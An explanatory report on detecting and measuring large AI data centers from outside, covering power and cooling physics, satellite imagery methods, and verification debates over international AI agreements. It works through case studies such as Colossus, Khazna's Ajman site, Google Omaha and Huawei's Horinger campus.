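# Finding large AI clusters from outside: power, heat, imagery and equipment purchases

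## What an AI cluster needs and what an outside observer can see

An AI cluster is a set of AI chips, usually in one building or on one campus, connected by a fast network so they can work on one job. The job may be training, in which a model learns from data, or answering users of a finished model. Training a leading language model takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use*, and developers finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

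Governments, researchers and rival companies often want to know where large AI clusters are and how big they are, and the owners do not always tell them. The chips are small and sit indoors, but a large cluster also needs a building, a great deal of electricity, a way to remove that energy as heat, and heavy equipment bought from suppliers. These are easier to detect than the chips, and an outsider without access to the chips or help from the owner has to rely on them.

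### From the chip to the campus

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), is the usual standard of comparison for AI chips. Eight H100s commonly share a server with ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. The servers go into racks, metal cabinets about the size of a fridge. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the measured power of such a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, where each rack holds five servers.

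Newer designs are denser. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW). Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of the largest sites, reports in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kW. Fans and air conditioners can cool an ordinary server room, but at AI densities operators need liquid coolant indoors and a lot of machinery outdoors.

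Racks stand in rows in data halls. The Emirati company Khazna, for example, announced a site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts (MW) each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a case study of its construction. Near the halls there is normally a substation, where transformers lower the grid's voltage, and sometimes a gas-fired power plant. Rows of diesel generators provide backup power during outages. The plans for one site of Project Rainier, which serves the AI company Anthropic, include 238. Cooling units sit on the roofs or on the ground along the walls.

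All this makes the campus much larger than the halls. At Colossus 1, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company xAI, the main building covers 0.07 of the site's 0.39 square kilometres. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the main buildings cover 0.36 of 3.5 square kilometres. Epoch AI compiled these figures from satellite images and published plans.

Outsiders can map buildings but not the network cables between them. In its database, Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings within roughly 10 km as one AI data center if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. One entry may therefore contain a single cluster or several.

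### Where the electricity goes

Transformers at the substation lower the voltage, and power supplies further in convert alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips use. Each step loses a little energy as heat. Inside the chips, the current switches transistors, and that energy also becomes heat. Computation does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. The energy that drives the fans ends up warming the air, and the light pulses that carry data out of the building carry very little energy. Apart from a short lag while water and walls warm up, a site that draws 100 MW of electricity therefore gives off 100 MW of heat.

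Epoch AI estimates, mostly from the specifications of GB200 systems, that about 41 MW of every 100 MW of a site's peak power reach the GPUs. Other parts of the servers take nearly 22 MW, and the switches and management machines outside the servers take about 9 MW. The remaining 28 or 29 MW go to cooling, conversion losses and lighting.

Coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and carries their heat to a separate loop of water, which pumps move towards the outdoor equipment. At some sites, a chiller, in effect a large refrigerator, transfers the heat to a cooling tower, where some of the water evaporates. Other sites use air-cooled chillers, in which fans pull outside air across the coils. Nvidia now designs racks to take in water at 45°C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool the water without refrigeration. This saves electricity, but the chips give off just as much heat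 and the coolers must still be outdoors.

### Units, and what 10,000 chips draw

IT power is the electricity that servers and network equipment draw. Total facility power adds cooling, conversion losses and lighting. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio between them:

PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data center's total power use to the power used by its computing equipment. Epoch AI's methodology cites a 2025 average of 1.09 across Google's data centers and an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW and above. For PUE at full load, when cooling demand is highest, Epoch assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

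Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of H100s that would match a site's peak speed at 8-bit precision, a compact number format that Epoch believes most frontier training runs now use. One H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second (FLOP/s), so

H100e = peak 8-bit FLOP/s ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The Brookhaven server's power draw peaked at about 8.4 kW while Latif and colleagues trained a language model on it, against a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW. That peak works out to 1.05 kW for each of the eight GPUs, including its share of the rest of the server, so 10,000 GPUs would draw 10.5 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how to enforce AI agreements, gives a matching rule of thumb that 10,000 H100e draw about 10 MW and give off about 10 MW of heat.

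The rule underestimates the power a whole site needs. With the rated 10.2 kW per server and Epoch's 14% allowance for equipment outside the servers, IT power comes to 14.5 MW, and a PUE of 1.4 brings the total to about 20 MW. Engineers tend to size equipment by the ratings, as they did at Brookhaven, so an estimate based on counting chillers will be higher than the metered power. Power use also varies with the workload. The same server drew a median of 7.9 kW on the language model, 4.7 kW on a lighter image-recognition job and 1.9 kW when idle. Epoch AI estimates that the large sites in its database use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

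Newer chips change the conversion much more than any of this. Nvidia lists its Vera Rubin GPU at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit training, so one chip equals 8.8 H100e and a rack of 72 equals about 637. Sixteen of these racks match 10,000 H100s, which would fill 250 racks at five servers each. The server maker Supermicro allows 5 MW for sixteen Vera Rubin racks in its *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, or about 2,000 H100e per megawatt. Nvidia's figure of 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site gives about 3,500 H100e per megawatt. The H100 servers at Brookhaven give about 950, before any allowance for cooling. The GB300, which came between the H100 and Vera Rubin, gives about 1,200, using the power and speed that the research firm SemiAnalysis lists.

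The Rubin numbers are manufacturers' specifications and apply only to 8-bit work. At 16 bits the chip's speed falls to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, less than a quarter of its 8-bit speed, while an H100 loses only half. Even so, newer chips clearly deliver more computing capacity per megawatt, which makes large clusters harder to find. An agreement would probably limit computing capacity, but the signs visible from outside depend on power use. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW. A site of that size holds roughly 10,000 H100s, or Rubin racks equivalent to 20,000 to 35,000 H100s.

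An observer who has a site's power right still has to work out which chips are inside, because sites already differ in computing capacity per megawatt. The Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the highest IT power in Epoch's database, 1,037 MW, but ranks third in computing capacity with 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power, 946 MW, but more computing capacity, 1,112,000 H100e.

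### Who is looking, and for what

States have the strongest reason to look for clusters that nobody has announced. If governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want to check that the others were not running an undeclared cluster, and would rely partly on its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) lists visible-light and infrared satellites among the tools that intelligence services could apply within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining such images with information from equipment suppliers and inspections of suspect sites. With or without an agreement, a government may also want to judge how far a rival has got.

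Most of the public work comes from people with other aims. Epoch AI tracks the growth of the industry. SemiAnalysis sells companies a data center model that draws on satellite images, and AI developers can use the same kind of images to monitor competitors. Journalists also find sites. The New York Times first alerted Epoch to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. In Memphis, aerial photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, where xAI had permits for 15.

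These observers can tolerate different errors. An investor can still use an estimate of a site's capacity that is off by a quarter, and loses little by missing a small cluster in another country. For a state checking an agreement, missing a cluster is the error that matters most.

Search means looking for unknown sites over a wide area. Measurement means estimating the size of a known site and following it as it grows. Confirmation means testing whether one suspected site really is an AI cluster. Success at measurement is weak evidence of success at search, though people often cite it as if it were strong. Epoch's staff mostly begin with a company announcement, a news story or somebody else's database, and turn to imagery once they have at least a county to look in. The Federation of American Scientists study is on the whole favourable to satellite imagery, but still concludes that it is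 poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch.

Cost is part of the reason. Commercial images start at roughly $15 per square kilometre, so photographing all of Texas once would cost about $10 million at that price, while a campus of a few square kilometres costs very little to photograph. Confirming what a site contains is hard for a different reason, which is that the chips are under a roof. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite information can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers at all.

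### Resolution, revisit time and false alarms

The resolution of a satellite picture is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites supply free pictures at 10 metres, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. A cooling-tower fan at Google's site in Omaha is 5.5 metres across, smaller than one of those pixels, but at 30 centimetres it would span about 18 pixels. Analysts can identify most data center equipment at 50 centimetres, but Epoch prefers 30 or finer for counting fans. Thermal pictures are coarser. The commercial satellite HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, reaches 3.5 metres at best.

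Revisit time is the interval between one picture of a place and the next, and cloud can lengthen it. Monthly pictures are enough to follow a building project that takes the usual 18 to 30 months. They are too few to follow closely a project as fast as Colossus 1, which xAI reportedly built in 122 days, and are of little use for detecting a delivery of chips.

A wide search can quickly produce many false positives, which are sites that an observer flags wrongly. Suppose a country has 100,000 large industrial buildings and ten of them are undeclared clusters. A method that flags all ten clusters and only 1% of the other buildings would still give inspectors about 1,000 false positives along with the ten clusters.

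The severity of the problem depends on the reference class, meaning all the ordinary sites that look the same as a cluster to a given sensor or record. From above, a data hall looks like a warehouse except for its cooling units and generators. In a utility's records, a steady load of 10 MW might belong to a smelter, a chip factory, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the US alone. Combining imagery with power records rules out warehouses, which draw little power, and usually smelters, which look different from above. It may well not rule out cryptocurrency mines, which are also buildings full of computers that give off heat.

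The methods also differ in the access they require. A state can photograph another from orbit without permission, but aircraft and drones need access to airspace, and getting consumption records requires a cooperative utility or a source inside one. The main signs appear at different points in a site's life.

| Sign | Who can observe it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Anyone with satellite pictures; local permit offices | From site clearing onward |
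| Cooling equipment | Anyone with high-resolution pictures | Late construction onward |
| Heat | States; buyers of thermal pictures; drone operators with airspace access | While the site runs |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators; the public where filings are open | Connection request before operation; load once the site runs |
| Fuel | Fuel suppliers; air-quality regulators; anyone who can spot turbines | Permit stage, then whenever generators run |
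| Purchases | Manufacturers, shippers and customs officers | Before and during construction |

Before a data center's roof goes on, pictures of the foundations may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. After that, an analyst has to estimate the building's contents from the equipment outside.

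## Three views of how much can be found from outside

Researchers disagree about how much an outsider can find. Some think the largest clusters are too big to hide. Others think outsiders mainly find the clusters that nobody has tried to hide. A third group sees outside observation as a way to decide where to send inspectors. These views conflict less than they seem to, because each group has different clusters and owners in mind.

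### Too big to hide

*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the chillers a large site needs are hard to hide, because they have to stand outdoors. Epoch AI's staff check satellite images against permits and hardware specifications, and say that this lets them estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". Epoch AI also considers the popular comparison with the Manhattan Project somewhat misleading, since AI projects of this size are much harder to keep secret.

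Construction gives outsiders more to notice. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025, and any of them could have told others about it. Sites in Epoch's database take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt (GW) of power, long enough for at least a dozen monthly pictures. The need for electricity also narrows the list of countries worth searching. Epoch expects AI data centers in the US to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American generation but half of France's and 90% of Britain's, so few countries could run that much AI computing without straining their grids.

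An owner could still roof over the chillers or put the whole building underground. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue that infrared imaging could reveal even sites that ordinary images miss, because the heat from so many chips is difficult to mask. They are partly right, since a roof does not reduce the heat. But their table of evasion techniques includes building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water, where it would spread out. They drew their list of methods from published work and informal interviews with experts and call it an initial step, so their claim about infrared is an expectation rather than a test result. Scher and Thiergart also rate satellite surveillance as highly feasible, though they doubt it can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers.

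Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for international security, depends on rival states being able to find each other's clusters so that they know which sites to attack. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, put it forward in 2025 and named it after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It concerns superintelligence, by which they mean AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. A state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, so states watch their rivals' progress. If one makes a serious bid for superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks, missile strikes or other military action. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid.

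The proposal depends on clusters being visible, but that dependence is not evidence that they are. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists transparency about AI infrastructure among the conditions for a stable regime, along with clear escalation protocols and data centers built away from cities. States that open their data centers to scrutiny make them easier to observe, so Hendrycks and his co-authors do not seem to be relying on satellites alone. They also rely on spying, which they expect to be fairly easy.

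*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, disputes that rivals could observe each other well enough for deterrence to work. Its author worries about mistakes in both directions. The US might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or American spies might miss a new model architecture that put China ahead. The author's example of a surprise is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after using much less money and infrastructure than American developers needed for their leading models.

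Most of these objections are about research progress and what a cluster is doing. A state could map every cluster its rival owns and still make both mistakes. One objection is about finding clusters. The author expects developers to spread the work over many laboratories and sites, and an intelligence service would have to locate and watch them all.

### Found because nobody hid them

Epoch has succeeded mostly because owners were not hiding their sites. Its database started with 13 sites, all in the US, where companies announce their projects and often have to file public permits. Even there, some construction information never becomes public because state and local laws vary, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

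Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread. The Federation of American Scientists study summarises their argument as being that the number and type of chips and the power consumption are all difficult to determine from a picture. An analyst needs this information to estimate a building's computing capacity. Power consumption alone is not enough, because computing capacity per megawatt varies so much from chip to chip.

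According to the study, no satellite picture shows the chips, but pictures are still valuable for checking visible construction and making broad estimates of capacity. Both of its cases support this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures at Ajman were complete, but a picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. At Colossus 1, Epoch's method of counting cooling units gave a range of 200–500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

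Heim and Pilz therefore look too pessimistic about estimating power, at least if a range that wide is acceptable. The study does not really contradict them on the number and type of chips. Neither case tests whether images can reveal a hidden site, since analysts already knew where both sites were.

Koopmanschap and Barten have a more general reason for doubt. They divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: making sure that monitored chips are not used to break the rules, making sure that new chips reach monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They then ask which task becomes impossible first as a violation needs less computing.

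Inspectors can check known chips one by one, so a lower limit gives them more work but doesn't make the task impossible. Monitors can track new chips by watching a small number of factories, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. There is no such bottleneck for hidden clusters. Smaller clusters look more ordinary, and there are more ordinary buildings to confuse them with. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden clusters is the first task to fail. If the owner is actively hiding, they think nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they say active concealment needs much more study.

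It is much easier to learn who owns AI chips than where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15%. The low figure partly reflects Epoch's choice to catalogue only large sites, and a government that wanted a full list could surely locate more. Investigators could probably also trace many of the 4.5 million chips whose owners Epoch has not identified. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to be unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s would nearly match Colossus 2.

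### A guide for inspectors

Researchers who design whole verification schemes usually rely less on outside observation. Baker and colleagues, for example, propose combining satellite images with supplier information and inspections. Harack and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), combine satellites, aircraft, power monitoring and human sources with challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspect site. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification, including these two. Six of the eight use satellite surveillance, and all six also use on-site inspectors.

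In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan its inspections, as Wasil and colleagues note. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends a similar role for images in future AI agreements. An image used this way only has to give inspectors a good reason to visit a building, not prove that it contains an AI cluster.

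The dispute over gas turbines at Colossus 1 worked in much the same way, on a small scale and without a treaty. The aerial photographs would have meant little without the permit records, but together they gave residents grounds to complain, and xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12 turbines, within the permitted limit of 15.

Wasil and colleagues defend using several methods by comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, but the next may stop a violation that slips through. Combining methods helps less if they share the same weaknesses. One evasion technique they list is putting a data center inside a power plant, which would make its electricity use hard to pick out. The plant's own waste heat and heavy electrical equipment could also hide the cluster's, so a single decision might weaken three methods at once.

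The other weakness is that inspections, as Wasil and colleagues classify them, need the suspected state's approval. If it refuses, its rivals must rely on what they can learn from outside. A refusal is suspicious, but a state may also refuse in order to protect military or commercial secrets.

### Different clusters, owners and standards of proof

Much of the disagreement disappears once the assumptions are side by side.

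| View | Clusters in mind | Owner in mind | What observers have to achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too big to hide | Hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts | Usually a company that announces its projects | Find a site and estimate its capacity |
| Found because nobody hid them | From about 100 MW down to a few racks | A state or company that may be hiding | Miss nothing above a set size |
| A guide for inspectors | Whatever an agreement covers | A state that has accepted some inspections | Give inspectors a good reason to visit |

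Epoch AI's view and that of Koopmanschap and Barten could easily both be right, because Epoch is writing about sites with hundreds of thousands or millions of H100e, while most of Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts are about smaller clusters. They accept that even 100,000 H100e would be difficult to conceal. Wasil and colleagues are harder to place in the table, because they assume the owner is trying to hide the cluster and still expect infrared imagery to reveal it.

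The standard of proof matters as much as the size of the cluster. If a satellite picture shows a large building with rows of chillers where nobody has announced a data center, that is a good reason to ask for an inspection but a poor one for a missile strike, since the building may only be running a chatbot for consumers. And however many such buildings a search finds, it could have missed another.

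The remaining disagreement is about clusters of roughly 10 MW to a few hundred megawatts whose owners are determined to hide them, and it centers on three questions.

### The questions in dispute

The owner of a cluster may try to hide its buildings, heat, electricity use and purchases. How useful each sign is depends on how many ordinary sites look the same and whether hiding it leaves another sign exposed. Burying a 100 MW cluster hides the roof, but the cluster still needs 100 MW of electricity and the transformers to deliver it. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data for imports of AI chips that exceed what a region's declared sites need, but a state could make its own chips or use older ones. They also suggest tracking large payments for AI hardware, but a buyer could use shell companies. Finally, they would estimate a site's computing from the energy it receives, though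 they warn that coarse readings may reveal only large violations.

The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare differ widely on how small a dangerous cluster can be. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would prohibit computing speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 8-bit precision, these limits correspond to about 50,000 and 5,000 H100s. A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for any cluster of more than 16 H100s.

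The limits on total training compute vary even more, from 10²⁴ operations in the draft agreement to 10²⁷ in the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues. A cluster's fastest possible time to reach a limit is

time = training compute ÷ (number of H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s)

A cluster of 10,000 H100e, about the smallest that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find, would need at least 19 months to reach 10²⁷ operations. It could reach 10²⁴ in 14 hours, and sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, could do so in a year. Real training runs take longer because chips do not sustain their peak speed, but the comparison holds. Satellites might therefore find most of the clusters that matter if the limit is 10²⁷, but they would miss a great many if it is 10²⁴.

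Better algorithms further reduce the size at which a cluster becomes dangerous, because they let developers reach the same abilities with less computing. Owners could also split a large training run among several small sites. In late 2025 Epoch AI guessed that developers would keep training in single data centers for the next two years, but called this far from clear. An owner who wants to avoid detection has more reason to split the work than a commercial developer does.

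Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a large site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. That hardware would cost the same in a site hidden underground, so even if secrecy doubled the cost of everything else, the total would rise by about a third, to $58 billion. A company competing on price could hardly afford that, but a government might well pay it if it believed that superintelligence would decide the balance of power.

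Delay could be the greater drawback of concealment. Epoch estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and concealment added two years to construction, a cluster designed for a leading training run would open when rivals' runs were 25 times as large as the one it was designed for.

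## Finding and measuring data centers in satellite images

Outsiders who study AI data centers rely heavily on electro-optical images, which are satellite pictures made from reflected sunlight. Epoch AI's *Methodology* is the most detailed public account of how to use them. Epoch's staff first learn that a site exists, then find it in a picture, estimate its power from the equipment outside, and work out which chips that power could run. Pictures help most with the middle two steps, because they seldom seem to provide the first lead and show almost nothing about the chips.

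### From a news story to a building

Epoch AI's staff get most of their leads from text. For example, they already had OpenAI's Abilene site in an older list of GPU clusters, and they learned of the developer Crusoe's Goodnight data center from the data company Aterio.

A lead may name only a city or a county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the staff looked over the county in Google Earth and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They zoomed in and saw buildings that could have been data centers, which matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The search was quick, but it depended on knowing both the county and what Amazon's buildings look like, and someone looking for an unknown owner's first project would know neither.

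The free Sentinel-2 pictures are frequent enough to date the main stages of construction, but it is much harder to tell early on what is being built. The Federation of American Scientists study includes a sharper picture of Khazna's site in Ajman from 3 May 2024, more than five months before the company announced the project. It shows two fenced construction yards, some temporary storage units and a housing development going up to the east, but nothing that points to a data center.

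If Epoch AI's staff can't find a data center in satellite images, they search text again with AI tools for a more precise address, which they often find in a permit. American data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Once they have the location, they buy an existing high-resolution picture or pay for a satellite to take a new one.

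### Telling a data hall from a warehouse

Data halls and warehouses are both large and box-shaped, often with flat, pale roofs, so the Federation of American Scientists study recommends looking at the building's edges. If only trucks and loading areas are visible there, the building is probably a warehouse. Epoch AI recognises data halls by a combination of three kinds of machinery.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Complications |
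|---|---|---|
| Cooling units | Rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof; the fans may look like dark holes | Some buildings have no obvious outdoor units, and water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in regular rows along the building, without fans, sometimes with exhaust stacks | They look much like shipping containers |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | In China and the United Arab Emirates it may be indoors; it may also belong to a neighbour |

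The combination matters because each item is common elsewhere. A factory may well have a substation and cooling towers, and a hospital has backup generators. Few ordinary buildings have both dozens of generators and enough cooling for tens of megawatts.

Identifying the type of cooling requires the sharpest images. Cooling towers have a few large fans, several feet across, and are easy to recognise. Air-cooled chillers have many small fans, with 24 on each unit at Abilene.

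These are rules of thumb, and large sites do not always fit them. Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, combines weatherproof tents, rented space and the company's traditional buildings, 404 Media reported. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the Federation of American Scientists analyst thought the main building might not be recognisable on its own, but identified it from its size and the equipment around it. The analyst regards automated detection as mostly conceptual so far, because it would need many training images and a reliable way to exclude other industrial sites.

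### From fans to megawatts

A satellite image can show the power lines into a data center but not how much electricity they carry. Cooling equipment is a better guide to power use, because nearly all the energy a data center uses becomes heat that it has to remove. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and looked for relationships between their capacity and features visible from above. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans predicts the capacity. Cooling towers have a separate model, and fan diameter and the unit's floor area also help.

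An analyst identifies the type of unit, estimates the capacity of one, counts the rest, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that the units remove from power supplies and lights, in addition to heat from the computers. Total cooling capacity should therefore be between IT power and facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE. For a large cloud company with an assumed peak PUE of 1.2, a wrong overhead can change the estimate by at most 20%. Larger errors must come from the capacity of each unit or from the assumption that the owner uses all of that capacity.

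Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, is a good example of both the method's accuracy and its limits. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' capacity in a different form, as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

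144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, which is very close for a calculation that starts from the width of fans in a photograph.

However, the match confirms the size of the towers, not how much electricity the building uses. The conversion assumes the water cools by about 5.6°C in a tower. If it cools by less, the tower sheds less heat at the same flow. If the owner installs spare towers, the building may never need their full capacity.

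At Omaha, dividing the towers' cooling capacity of 210.5 MW by an overhead between 1 and 1.2 gives an IT power of at least 175 MW. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts each building's IT power at 79 MW, which at a peak PUE of 1.2 means about 95 MW for the whole building. The towers can apparently shed more than twice the heat the building produces, probably because of spare towers and cautious engineering. An analyst with only the image and the formula would have overestimated the building's power by more than a factor of two, even after measuring the towers almost perfectly.

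### How far off the estimates are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it, for instance at what fan speed, which a photograph does not show. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases its staff obtained the actual cooling capacity, and their estimates were nearly perfect. Where they could compare the model's predictions with another figure, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, the predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure.

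Those results probably overstate the model's accuracy. The largest error was higher before Epoch tuned the model, partly on the same reference data, and some of the reference figures are estimates. A further, more cautious analysis by Epoch suggests that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that means a four in five chance that the true value is between about 71 and 140 MW.

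Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. When Epoch's staff applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 GW. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water and so shed much less heat for their size. The estimate was plainly unrealistic for a building of that size, but the mistake would have been much harder to notice if the wrong model had given a believable number.

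The best protection is to estimate the power in several ways. Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power of a building at Stargate Abilene, some from direct reports and others from Epoch's cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and the staff settled on 147 MW. The highest is 1.37 times the lowest, which is good agreement. But Abilene is unusually well documented. Crusoe, which built it, published the site's power capacity and number of GPUs in a 2024 report. Someone measuring a secret site would have only estimates based on the cooling units, the substation and perhaps the generators, and these might not agree.

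Owners have often bought enough backup generators to run a whole data center at peak load, so an analyst could estimate the site's peak power by multiplying the number of generators by the capacity of each. This method is becoming less useful because some sites have much less backup, which Epoch finds increasingly common at the largest ones.

Epoch's cooling model does not currently cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the AI processors that Amazon designs. The omission matters because Amazon owns the site with the highest IT power in the database. The building's design also weakens Epoch's argument that cooling equipment makes large data centers hard to hide. Epoch expects the design to become less viable as racks draw more power, which is plausible, but an owner who wanted secrecy could accept less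 dense racks and a bigger building.

### Announcements checked against pictures

Satellite images are more useful for tracking construction than for measuring power. An analyst at the Federation of American Scientists compared Khazna's announcements about its Ajman data center with a series of images, most from Google Earth and the rest from Sentinel-2.

| Date | Khazna's announcement | Visible on the ground |
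|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | None yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work has begun; operation by the third quarter of 2025 | A marked perimeter and disturbed ground, later a paved road |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete; initial phase due in December 2026 | Unfinished foundations |
| May–June 2025 | None compared | Pale slabs, probably concrete, over the dark foundation layer |
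| August 2025 | None compared | Steel frame nearing completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| November 2025 | None compared | Roof well advanced |

The October 2024 announcement was accurate about the start of work. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a dark line inside the perimeter, and a sharper image from a month later shows that the line was the beginning of a road.

The main evidence against the claim about steel is the pictures from May and June, which show builders still covering the foundations. The April picture alone would not disprove the claim, because it was taken 18 days before the press release. The analyst acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

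The opening date had also slipped. The foundations were still unfinished in April 2025, so the data center clearly could not open by September, and the same press release gave December 2026 for the first phase. An investor or government relying on the original announcement would have expected the computing capacity more than a year too early. The discrepancy may not have been deliberate, since construction plans change, but companies also have an incentive to announce optimistic dates. Satellite images also show delays that owners have little reason to publicize. Epoch AI, for example, saw that work on the second phase of Fairwater had paused.

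The Federation of American Scientists analyst compared satellite images of Colossus 1 with public records. The substations there are a better test of measurement than the best-known discrepancy, which was between xAI's permits and the gas turbines on the site. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published an annotated satellite image that marked an existing 8 MW substation to the northeast and the site of a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation to the southeast. It is roughly the same size as the northwestern one, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

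The estimate was right, or nearly right. In May 2025 the utility had announced that xAI was drawing 8 MW through the old substation and 142 MW through the new one, and that it was building another to supply a further 150 MW. But the announcement came before the picture, and the analyst needed the utility's figures to know how much power a substation of that size could deliver. The case shows that size is a reasonable guide to capacity when a comparable substation is nearby.

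The cooling equipment at the same site gave a much less precise estimate, between 200 and 500 MW. Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so the estimate depends on getting two models right. The analyst also worked on Epoch's annotations of the site, so the case illustrates Epoch's method but does not test it independently.

Satellite images reveal less about a data center once it is finished, because the outside hardly changes. Cars in the parking lot show only that staff are probably there. To find signs that the site is operating, analysts need to look more closely at the cooling equipment, as Epoch's work on a Chinese site shows.

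### Huawei's site at Horinger

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch published a report on the campus on 6 November 2026, and Cottier and Bye (2026) summarized the report in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

The campus has three zones, all with nearly identical three-storey buildings. A high-resolution picture from August 2026 shows three cooling towers and several small chillers on one building in the northern zone. Another building there has no discernible cooling equipment. Buildings in the southern and western zones have far more cooling equipment. At the northern and southern buildings that Cottier and Bye compare, the cooling had not changed for at least six months, so the northern buildings were probably not just waiting for more to be installed. They concluded that the northern zone was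 unlikely to contain powerful AI chips and left it out.
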